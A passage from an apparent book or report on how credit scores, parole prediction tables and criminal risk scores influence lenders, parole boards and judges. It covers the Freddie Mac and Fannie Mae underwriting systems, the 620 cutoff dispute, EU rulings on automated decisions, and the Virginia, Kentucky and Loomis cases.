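| FICO score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | Over 790 (−16) |
| Debt ratio | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | Fixed (0) | Fixed (0) | Adjustable (+6) |
| Total risk units | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Within the limit? | Yes | No | Yes |

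Borrower A passes despite spending more than half of their income on debt, while Borrower B, who spends less than a third and has a score above 620, fails. Traditional guidelines normally capped the debt ratio at 36%, so an underwriter trained on them would have been inclined to fail A and pass B.

Freddie Mac was soon able to compare the two approaches. It had bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender, then found that their risk characteristics fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours and judged about half good enough to buy. Underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 and also accepted about half, but their choices differed substantially from the worksheet results. Over the next three years, the loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. The loans that the underwriters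 rejected performed about as well as the ones they accepted. John Straka, a Freddie Mac manager who described the exercise in 2000, compared the underwriters' results to flipping coins.

This is unusually good evidence for the view that scores gained authority because they were accurate, since Freddie Mac already owned the loans and could track even the rejected ones. But the loans came from one lender and had already raised concerns, so underwriters might have done better on an ordinary mix of applications. Freddie Mac also had an interest in the success of its own system.

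Freddie Mac reassessed the same loans with the 1995 version of Loan Prospector, its automated underwriting software. The software and the underwriters, each deciding alone, disagreed on 48.3% of the loans. Loans that the software accepted and the underwriters had rejected made up 20.8% of the sample, and loans that it rejected and they had accepted made up 27.5%. If underwriters had worked with the software on files like these and overridden it on 5% of them, they would have deferred to it in about 90% of disagreements.

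By 2000 Freddie Mac trusted its software enough to loosen the approval criteria. The new version accepted more than 87% of the sample, compared with the underwriters' 51.6%, and the loans it accepted still had a lower delinquency rate than those the underwriters accepted. The small group it refused must have fallen behind on payments at about three times the average rate. Automation therefore let many more people borrow, including some with high debts but good scores whom the old guidelines would have excluded.

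Loan Prospector also changed what a lender gained by following the output. When it returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. When it returned "caution" or "refer", the lender had to do more screening before offering the loan for sale. The lender could still make any loan, but if it went against the output, it might have to keep the loan and wait up to thirty years to be repaid. Fannie Mae's version, Desktop Underwriter, worked similarly.

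Lenders also faced a cost after the sale, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can make them buy back loans that did not meet the companies' guidelines. The companies did so more often after house prices fell in the late 2000s. Foote and colleagues report that lenders responded by following the companies' policies more carefully, which probably slowed refinancing. One would expect this response from liability shifting, but the finding concerns the guidelines as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the credit score.

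Other investors also needed a way to compare loans. Standard & Poor's, which rates securities for investors, worked with Freddie Mac on loans that neither Freddie Mac nor Fannie Mae would buy. Standard & Poor's offered to validate other companies' underwriting software and used FICO scores as one of its tests. This put pressure on developers to include the scores. In 1998, only half of prime mortgages and 30% of non-prime ones had a credit score in their underwriting data, but by 2003 virtually all of them did.

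Poon argues that Freddie Mac had intended 660 as a minimum that other facts about the loan could outweigh. But the number was easy for everyone to use without the rest of the formula, and 660 became the accepted boundary of prime lending. Lenders who served people below it became "subprime" lenders. Instead of refusing these borrowers, they often charged higher interest rates for lower scores. The people who had been hardest to lend to under the old guidelines could now get a mortgage, on terms that depended largely on their score.

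Fannie Mae's later behaviour suggests that accuracy was not the only reason for keeping FICO scores. After politicians and others complained that the scores were opaque, Fannie Mae removed them from the calculation inside Desktop Underwriter and assessed credit records directly, but it still required lenders to supply a FICO score with each loan. Poon concludes that investors needed the score to compare Fannie Mae's securities with others. The requirement outlasted the score's role in judging borrowers, which is strong evidence that standardization helped keep the score in use.

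Credit scores were meant to limit brokers' freedom to adjust mortgage applications. Borrowers learned about the scores late, when brokers began telling rejected customers that their FICO score was the reason. Protests followed, and in 2000 California gave consumers a right to know their scores. Fair Isaac responded by setting up a website where people could buy them.

### The dispute over 620

The 620 threshold later became evidence in the debate over whether securitization had made lenders careless before the 2008 financial crisis. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared borrowers with scores just above and just below 620. People with scores of 619 and 621 are almost equally risky, so a sharp difference in how their loans perform should reflect a difference in how lenders treated them.

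Keys and his co-authors looked at securitized subprime loans for which borrowers had provided little proof of income. They found about twice as many loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. They concluded that investors bought loans above 620 more readily, and that lenders who expected to sell a loan put less effort into checking what the score left out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure.

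Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, proposed a different cause. Closer checks cost about the same for every applicant but are more useful when the applicant is riskier, so a lender may sensibly reserve them for those who score below some cutoff. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told lenders to use 620. On this account, lenders would check borrowers at 619 more closely even if they intended to keep every loan.

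An invented example shows how such a policy could produce both of the patterns that Keys and his co-authors found. Suppose 100 people apply with a score of 619 and another 100 with 621, and ten in each group would default. The lender approves everyone at 621. At 619 it makes detailed checks and refuses 40 people, including five who would have defaulted. It therefore makes 100 loans at 621, with a default rate of 10%, and 60 loans at 619, with a default rate of 8.3%. The lender makes more loans above the threshold, and those loans default a fifth more often, even though securitization has played no part.

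Bubb and Kaufman tested the two explanations with data that included loans the lenders had kept. If ease of sale caused the weaker checks, the share of loans sold should also jump at 620. Among mortgages too large for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold to investors did not. Keys and his co-authors replied in 2012 that the time a loan takes to sell also matters, because a lender that holds a loan for longer bears more of the risk that the borrower defaults early.

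Stamper's letter favours Bubb and Kaufman's account of where the threshold came from, since Stamper requested particularly detailed reviews below 620 several years before the subprime boom. Investors' demand may still have reinforced the habit later. Both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at borrowers above the threshold. Freddie Mac had introduced it to direct more attention to weak applications, but it also led lenders to give much less attention to applications only a point or two stronger.

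### Which scores US lenders may use now

Until November 2025, Fannie Mae required a minimum credit score of 620 for loans assessed by its Desktop Underwriter software. Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025) explains that, for applications begun on or after 16 November, Fannie Mae relies on the software's own analysis of risk factors. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*. A score of 610 therefore no longer makes a person ineligible by itself. But the change replaced the minimum score with another calculated output, so it did not return the decision to an underwriter.

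Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) also extended the protection it offers lenders against later claims over debts that the borrower had failed to disclose. Such protection gives lenders another reason to follow Fannie Mae's procedures.

The FICO score has also lost its monopoly. For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a score from one model, now called Classic FICO, for every borrower who had such a score. In 2018 Congress told their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to set up a process for approving alternatives. In 2022 the agency approved two, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, and planned to make lenders supply both with every loan. It has since moved to letting lenders choose.

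According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (updated October 2026), all approved lenders have been able to use VantageScore 4.0 since 9 September 2026. They may choose between it and Classic FICO for each loan, but must use the same model for everyone applying for that loan. Once (2026) reports in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* that 37% of the conventional applications in Desktop Underwriter already included a VantageScore in September.

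FICO 10T will take longer, with a pilot due in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028, although the agency warns that these dates may change. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many borrowers with small deposits, will accept both newer scores from 1 January 2027. As of October, the FHFA had set no date for retiring Classic FICO. Baynes (2026), in *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*, describes the November timetable as preparation for that step and says the wider changeover is tentatively set for 2028.

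Competition between credit scores means that the same borrower can face different fees, a problem that a single standard avoided. An executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage described customers with a FICO score of, say, 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Upfront fees depend on the score, so the choice of model could save such a borrower thousands of dollars, even though the borrower is no more likely to repay. For people with long credit histories, VantageScore may be the lower of the two. If lenders always submit the more favourable score, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will collect lower fees for the same risk. On 30 September they adjusted their fees to align them across the two models. Someone will have to repeat this adjustment for each new scoring model if a score of 700 is to keep the same meaning for investors.

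### When making a score counts as making a decision

American law let the buyers of mortgages decide how much a credit score should count, while in Europe the question reached the courts through data protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorized by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent.

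The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method, but withheld the details of the calculation as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

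Hesse's data protection commissioner sided with SCHUFA, and OQ challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice ruled that it could in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and it readily found that SCHUFA's processing was automated. In deciding whether the score significantly affected OQ, it relied on a factual finding by the judges in Wiesbaden that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. Because the score played a determining role, the Court held that producing it was itself a decision. Article 22 therefore applied to SCHUFA even though a bank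 made the final decision on the loan.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in people's rights. A person subject to an automated decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ this information, and the bank generally could not have provided it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

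Under the ruling, if lenders follow a score closely enough, the company that produces it must fit one of the exceptions, even if the lender formally makes the decision. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let people put their case to a human and contest the result. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because it regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

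Measured by the deference rate, the evidence that banks deferred to SCHUFA was still fairly weak, since the banks may have had other reasons to refuse most of the same people. The judges did not need to settle this, because they were asking how strongly the score was connected to the outcome for the applicant. They also did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as one that "draws strongly" on it, which leaves room for argument about lenders that depart from the score in, say, one case in five.

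A week later, Nathan Genicot raised a more practical objection in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). He welcomed the ruling but pointed out that a score's legal status now depends on what its buyer does with it. If one bank automatically refuses everyone who scores below 90%, while another weighs the score against income and savings, OQ's 85.96% would be a decision when SCHUFA sent it to the first bank and only information when it sent it to the second. Yet SCHUFA has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know who will buy the score or why. Landlords, employers and insurers may use the score too.

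Genicot suggests treating every score from a credit agency as a decision. He compares this with US law, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, however lenders use the scores. The proposal would give agencies and consumers a clear rule. It would also impose a decision-maker's duties on agencies whose customers treat scores as one piece of information among many. Those customers would have less reason to keep using their own judgment.

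The Court of Justice returned to the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her personal data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's. An agency could therefore no longer decide for itself what to withhold, as SCHUFA had done with OQ.

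In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. The change would remove the most obvious objection to an automatic refusal, that a bank employee could have read the file.

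## Parole prediction tables and the US federal guidelines

Parole is the release of a prisoner before the sentence ends, under supervision and on condition of good behaviour. In the early twentieth century, American states gave parole boards wide power over how long people stayed in prison, and the boards had to judge who would reoffend. In 1928 a sociologist offered them a table to help predict this. Illinois was the only state to use one until the 1960s. California and the federal government then adopted prediction instruments in the 1970s, and 26 more states had followed by 2004, according to the book review *History, Race, and Prediction*. The Illinois board could ignore its table, but federal officials had to explain in writing any departure from the customary prison term linked to a prisoner's score.

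### One point for each favourable factor

Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, examined the records of 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how Burgess sorted the men by 21 factors, such as type of offence and number of associates, and calculated how often the men in each category had violated parole. A category with a violation rate below the overall rate earned one point, and any other category earned none.

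Suppose a burglar comes before the board and the overall violation rate is 28.5%. The category rates here are invented.

| Factor | The burglar's category | Violation rate in that category | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work record | Regular work | 12% | 1 |
| Criminal record | No earlier conviction | 21% | 1 |
| Associates in the crime | One | 28% | 1 |
| Marital status | Single | 30% | 0 |
| Neighbourhood | Rooming-house district | 38% | 0 |

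If he earns seven more points from the other 16 factors, his score is 10. Burgess's published table, which covers 1,000 men, then gives his risk.

| Score | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

The burglar's risk is 34.1%. His regular work counts for no more than having had a single accomplice, although it is a much better sign. Unlike credit scorecards, Burgess's method did not weight each fact or correct for overlap between facts. This made less difference than one might expect. In a study of 1,192 Minnesota cases, weighted and unweighted scores put parolees in nearly the same order.

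The table separates groups well but is much less useful for predicting what one man will do. A board that expected all 1,000 men to succeed would be wrong about 285. If it used the table and expected failure only from men with six points or fewer, it would still be wrong about 243, an improvement of roughly 15%. Schuessler reports an average improvement of 16% across 22 published tables.

### What Illinois did with the tables, and why other states did not follow

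Illinois began using Burgess's method in 1933, according to Stevenson and Cox's *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026). Sociologists working in the prisons calculated the scores and reported them to the parole board, which could weigh them as it liked.

The tables went out of date quickly. Among 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, violation rates were lower at every score than the state's 1938 table predicted, by about 13% on average. Schuessler describes the table as "equipped with memory but not foresight". The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin later found a way to update it every year. First-year violators made up a fairly constant share of all parolees who violated within five years, so he could revise the forecast using only first-year figures.

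Burgess's factors caused a different problem. They included race or nationality, "mental age" and "social types" such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well. Stevenson and Cox argue that the table grew out of eugenic criminology, which attributed crime to inborn defects and sought to separate reformable prisoners from incorrigible ones. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, but he mostly wrote about social causes of crime, so part of their argument rests on indirect evidence. Their criticism that nearly all the data dated from around the time of sentencing is better supported. The table therefore gave almost no evidence of whether a prisoner had since reformed, which was supposed to determine his release date.

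Schuessler attributes the method's slow spread to political, legal, economic and ideological circumstances, and concedes that the tables had done little to reduce uncertainty about individuals. Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, attributes it to a lack of money rather than a lack of will. In the early 1970s, researchers from the National Council on Crime and Delinquency offered the US Board of Parole a table from California. Board members objected that its seven factors were too few and that a prisoner's score was fixed on admission, whatever he did afterwards. The researchers knew that extra factors would largely repeat information already in the table, but they built a new table with twenty factors, and the Board agreed to try it.

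### An experiment on the federal board

Between November 1971 and June 1972 the researchers added the new table to a sample of case files, chosen by the last digit of the prisoner's number. The table gave the prisoner's statistical chance of succeeding on parole. Board members' estimates correlated with this figure at 0.74 when they saw it and at 0.53 when they did not. The wording of the forms may explain part of that gap, because members were asked to "adjust" the table's figure when they had it and to supply their own when they did not.

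The table also affected decisions. In files that the researchers did not change, the correlation between a good score and a shorter stay was 0.18. Adding the table without a form to fill in raised it to 0.35. But asking members to estimate the risk themselves, without a table, raised it to 0.29, so much of the effect may have come from prompting them to think about risk.

Parole board members lowered their estimates to match the table more readily than they raised them. The average chance of success was about 70% according to the table and about 61% according to members, whether or not they had seen the table. Fear of blame could explain this, since a parole board hears only about the people it was wrong to release. The members may also have been pessimistic in general.

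### Nine items and a grid

The Board piloted a scoring system in its northeastern region in October 1972 and extended it nationwide a year later. Hoffman and Beck (1974) explain in *Parole Decision-Making* how they built the version adopted in November 1973, the Salient Factor Score. They tested 66 variables against how 902 people released from federal prisons in early 1970 fared over the next two years. A favourable outcome meant no new sentence of 60 days or more, no return to prison for breaking parole rules and no outstanding warrant for absconding.

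Hoffman and Beck used only some of the many predictive variables. They left out arrests that had not led to a conviction because they saw an ethical problem in using them against an individual. They dropped a history of escapes because it was rare, and the longest job held because it overlapped with recent employment. The nine remaining items are shown here as revised in 1975.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
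| Earlier convictions | None 2; one or two 1; more 0 |
| Earlier imprisonments | None 2; one or two 1; more 0 |
| First imprisoned at 18 or older | 1 |
| Current offence did not involve car theft | 1 |
| Never had parole revoked or been imprisoned for a new offence on parole | 1 |
| No history of heroin or opiate dependence | 1 |
| Finished high school or an equivalent | 1 |
| Worked or studied for at least six of the last 24 months in the community | 1 |
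| Plans to live with spouse or children | 1 |

Hoffman and Beck chose simple addition partly because clerks would make fewer mistakes with it. More elaborate formulas also tended to lose their advantage on new cases. Among 1,581 other people released in 1970, outcomes were favourable for 55% of those with 0 to 3 points, 68% with 4 or 5, 79% with 6 to 8 and 91% with 9 to 11. The samples included people who never received parole and left prison when their sentences ran out, so the researchers could see what happened to people the Board had refused. Lenders cannot do this with rejected applicants.

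The Board then crossed these four groups with the severity of the offence to produce a customary time in prison. These rows come from the full grid for adults in Hoffman (1975), *Federal Parole Guidelines*.

| Severity of offence | 9–11 points | 6–8 points | 4–5 points | 0–3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (minor theft) | 6–10 months | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Moderate (theft of one car) | 12–16 months | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
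| Very high (robbery) | 26–36 months | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |

A robber with a poor score could expect to serve about twice as long as one with a very good score. A robber with 5 points faced 45 to 55 months, and one more point, for a high-school certificate, would have reduced this to 36 to 45. By 1982 the score no longer counted education, employment or family plans (Gottlieb 1982, *Federal Parole and Federal Sentencing*). Five of the six remaining items concerned the prisoner's criminal record, and the sixth was heroin or opiate dependence.

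Although the score excluded arrests without a conviction, unproven conduct could still lengthen a prisoner's stay through the severity rating. Examiners rated the severity of what they believed the prisoner had done, and could consider charges that prosecutors had dropped in a plea bargain. Someone accused of bank robbery who pleaded guilty to larceny could therefore be placed in the row for robbery.

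### Reasons only for departures

Before the guidelines, the Board announced its decisions without explanation. The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis called its performance "about as low in quality as anything I have seen" in the federal government. Under the new system, the Board gave written reasons to every prisoner it refused parole, and Hoffman reproduces two sample notices.

One notice is for a forger who has served 12 months. It lists his severity rating, his score of six and the resulting range of 16 to 20 months, states that a decision outside the guidelines "is not warranted", and sets a review in six months. The other is for a car thief whom the Board is holding beyond the top of his range because he took part in a large criminal conspiracy and has recently broken prison rules twice. An examiner could keep the forger in prison by filling in two ratings and a standard sentence, but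 had to cite specific facts about the car thief to depart from the guidelines.

The customary range was a default. Examiners could decide outside it, or replace the score with their own judgment of a prisoner's risk, if they explained why in writing. At first, a decision outside the range also needed an additional examiner's approval. In 1976 Congress wrote the guidelines into law and required "good cause" for departures.

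The format also gave the Board a defence that judges had already accepted, as one would expect from liability shifting. One judge, reviewing a notice of this kind, wrote that the prisoner "could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation".

In the first half of 1975, examiners went outside the guidelines in 16.2% of 5,993 initial decisions, below the range in 8.7% and above it in 7.5%. Departures toward earlier release were slightly more common, whereas one would expect them to be rarer if fear of blame had governed these decisions.

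The overall rate understates how often examiners departed from the guidelines when they had a choice. The Board could not hold anybody past the end of a sentence or release them before a minimum set by the judge, and it counted decisions forced by these limits as within the guidelines. In Gottlieb's figures for 1980, examiners departed in 17.4% of all decisions, but the sentence had determined the outcome in about 27%. In the rest, examiners departed roughly 24% of the time.

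Even so, in some of the remaining 76%, examiners agreed with the grid rather than deferring to it. The researchers had derived it from the Board's own past decisions, in which severity and prognosis had mattered most, so examiners would often have reached the same answer without it. Nobody recorded how often they would have disagreed. Examiners also had little time to justify an exception, since each held an average of twelve hearings a day.

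### From the parole board to the judge

The guidelines also changed when the decision was made. Most prisoners had a hearing within 120 days of starting their sentence and received a provisional release date. Bad behaviour could delay that date considerably, but outstanding work in prison programmes could bring it forward by at most five months for a prisoner with a guideline range of 43 to 48 months. The Parole Commission, as the Board was now called, had largely stopped trying to observe when a prisoner had reformed.

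If facts known at sentencing determined the release date, a judge could set that date as well as the Parole Commission could. Gottlieb reports that judges and lawyers were already trying to get around the parole guidelines, and that Congress was considering bills to replace the Commission with guidelines for judges.

The federal sentencing guidelines that followed summarize a defendant's record in a Criminal History Category. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (2005) compared how well this category and the Salient Factor Score predicted reoffending, and tested whether adding age and first-offender status would improve the category. Harcourt sees the category as the end of a long narrowing in the factors used for prediction. Burgess had included neighbourhoods and social types, but by the end of the twentieth century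 most statistical tools relied on the offence and the prior record.

### Were the tables better than the boards?

Psychologists call an experienced person's judgment *clinical* prediction, and the research that followed Paul Meehl's book generally found it no better than actuarial prediction. *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making* (Carroll, Wiener and colleagues, 1982) was an unusually direct test of clinical prediction by the Pennsylvania parole board. The researchers collected 1,035 decisions in which board members had filled in a questionnaire straight after interviewing the prisoner, and followed 838 of these people through their first year on parole. They compared seven judgments, including the predicted risk of new crime, with four outcomes, including new convictions and absconding. None of the judgments significantly predicted any of the outcomes, and the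 largest correlation was 0.06. Among the 88 people convicted of a new crime, however, members had some success in predicting how serious it would be.

One likely reason is that members relied heavily on behaviour in prison. Prisoners who broke minor rules there were more likely to break parole rules, but no more likely to be convicted of new crimes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the board, because the follow-up was missing 34% of the people with the worst prognoses and only 10% of the others. Losing more of the high-risk people makes any prediction look weaker. A formula based on three facts did better, with a correlation of 0.22, but the researchers had fitted it to the same parolees they tested it on. It also made no more correct predictions than assuming that everyone would succeed. The evidence for the federal score is stronger, because its correlation of 0.28 was measured among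 people whom Hoffman and Beck had not used to build it.

Hoffman and Beck found that tables published between 1951 and 1965 had performed about as well as theirs, yet almost no board had wanted them, so accuracy does not explain why boards adopted tables when they did. By the 1970s, critics and courts were attacking unexplained decisions, and experts had lost confidence that a board could tell when a prisoner had reformed. Pennsylvania's board introduced guidelines in 1979 and revised them in 1981. According to Carroll and colleagues, the board cared less about the modest gain in accuracy than about fairness and being able to account for its decisions. The revised guidelines still ranked conduct in prison first, because the state had no other way to reward good behaviour with earlier release.

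### Holding one person for a group's record

A table gives the failure rate of a group but cannot identify which members will fail. In the validation sample for the Salient Factor Score, 424 people had the lowest scores, and about 235 of them had favourable outcomes. Holding everyone in that group longer would have kept in more people who were going to succeed than who were going to fail.

Hoffman and Beck reply by comparing parole prediction to weather forecasting. A 60% chance of rain means that it rained on 60% of similar days. Nobody knows whether it will rain today, but the figure helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. A parole board makes thousands of decisions, and Hoffman and Beck argue that the fairest policy is the one with the fewest errors overall.

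The comparison ignores who bears the consequences of a mistake. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day inconveniences only themselves, but when a parole board is too cautious, the prisoner serves the extra months. Counting errors also treats a needless year in prison as equal to a new crime, a moral judgment that can't be derived from a table. In *Manhart*, the pension case, the US Supreme Court refused to allow each woman's payments to be based on a group average, even though the average was accurate.

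A better reply is that boards without tables also judge people by their resemblance to others. A member who distrusts a prisoner because men like him usually come back to prison is also using a group frequency, but from memory and unchecked. Stevenson and Cox, who are deeply critical of the tables' origins, accept that statistical prediction is not necessarily worse than a judge's intuition. The objection therefore applies to any extra time in prison that rests on a forecast, whoever makes it. With the grid, a prisoner could at least see how many months the forecast had added by comparing his range with the range for the same offence and a better score.

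## Reoffending scores used by judges, prisons and police

The federal parole board used a scoring grid it had built itself. Legislatures and ministries later introduced similar scores for judges, prison staff and police officers. By 2018, courts in at least 28 US states used such scores at sentencing, according to the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Judges in the states they studied often departed from the scores. Federal prison staff have little discretion to do so, while Spanish police may overrule their software but seldom do.

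### A checkbox in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the legislature wanted to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or a shorter stay in jail. The state's sentencing commission built a score from the records of 1,500 people to identify the quarter with the lowest risk, and courts began using it statewide in July 2002. The score added up points for facts such as age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record to predict a new felony conviction within three years. If the total fell below a cutoff, the judge saw a tick on the cover sheet next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

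Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff, as other economists had done with mortgage borrowers whose credit scores were around 620. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The box clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. The strictest judges diverted around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%.

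Virginia judges could ignore a ticked box recommending diversion from prison without explaining why. The state's sentencing guidelines recommended a range for each case, and a judge who went outside it had to justify the sentence in writing. A ticked box added diversion to the acceptable sentences but left the original range in place, so a judge who sent the person to prison still complied. Judges complied with the guidelines as a whole in about 80% of cases, but departed much more often from the diversion recommendation, where they did not have to give a reason. Some of the gap exists because a range is easier to satisfy than a single recommendation.

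Judges also departed from the score's recommendations systematically. Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated them riskier, but judges have long been lenient with young defendants, whom they consider less to blame. After courts adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges followed every recommendation.

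The reform did not reduce incarceration. Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the share of eligible offenders they diverted went from 34% to 33%. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either. In the version of the study they published in 2024, they again detected no gains and added that following the score strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

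Whether the judges were wrong to depart depends on what a sentence is for. The score estimated only the risk of a new conviction, so a judge who also wants the punishment to reflect blame would have reason to depart even from a perfectly accurate score. But racial disparities grew in the courts where the box had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. Prosecutors share responsibility for these results, since most convictions come from guilty pleas and the plea agreement often fixes the sentence.

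Virginia's separate score for sex offenders was meant to allow longer sentences, and a high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet sentences for rape fell on average after the score was introduced. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may therefore have given judges political cover for leniency they already favoured. Stevenson and Doleac offer this only as a possibility, but it is what liability shifting would predict.

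### A default in Kentucky that wore off

Kentucky courts had used some kind of pretrial score since the 1970s, though not consistently. In 2011, the state's legislature went further than Virginia's by requiring judges to consider the score when setting bail and making release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default but had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias*, a Kentucky Law Journal article.

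If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen from 63% to 100%. Instead it rose to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that the median judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overruling the default about two-thirds of the time.

At first, the law had more effect on whether defendants had to pay bail. An earlier study by Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that releases without bail rose 13 percentage points in the months after the change. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Many of the people who benefited could presumably have paid bail and been released anyway, which would explain why the overall release rate changed so little.

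Kentucky also provides an unusually good test of liability shifting, because many judges could already see each defendant's risk level before the law changed. The law attached a recommendation to the risk level but did not change how risk was calculated. If judges used the score only to learn about defendants, the recommendation should have made no difference. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which received a lenient recommendation after June 2011, with high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient decisions rose by 50% in the first group relative to the second.

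Part of this rise came from judges who had not looked at the scores until the law required it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient decisions in borderline cases to the recommendation alone. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low-risk.

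Albright argues that a recommendation protects judges from some of the consequences of a mistake, because whoever designed it shares the blame for a bad release. The results fit this explanation well, but they would also fit judges respecting a policy that their legislature had just announced. The study covers only the period to 2013, before much of the effect had worn off.

Lenient decisions can rise by a large percentage while judges still override the default often. If a judge used to release 25 of every 100 such defendants without money bail and now releases 37, lenient decisions have risen by almost half, but the judge still overrules the default 63 times. Overrides were also common outside Kentucky. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the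 time.

### Reasons for following a score

Judges can also rely too much on a score, which was the complaint in a Wisconsin case. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. He scored high on all three scales.

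The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The trial judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, in ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that the judge's use of a reoffending score at sentencing violated his right to due process. He could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, and he said the score denied him an individualized sentence and improperly took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use such scores. It found that the trial judge had acted properly because independent factors supported the sentence and the score was not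 the deciding factor in whether Loomis could be supervised safely in the community.

ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the court also required the scores to carry warnings about the tool's limitations. In a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that judges who consider such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

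Federal parole examiners needed specific reasons only when they departed from the grid. After *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge needs reasons besides the score to follow it. This should make judges less inclined to defer to the score, but the requirement is easy to meet. The trial judge in *Loomis* said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. Nobody could verify this, because the judge had not recorded a sentence before seeing the score.

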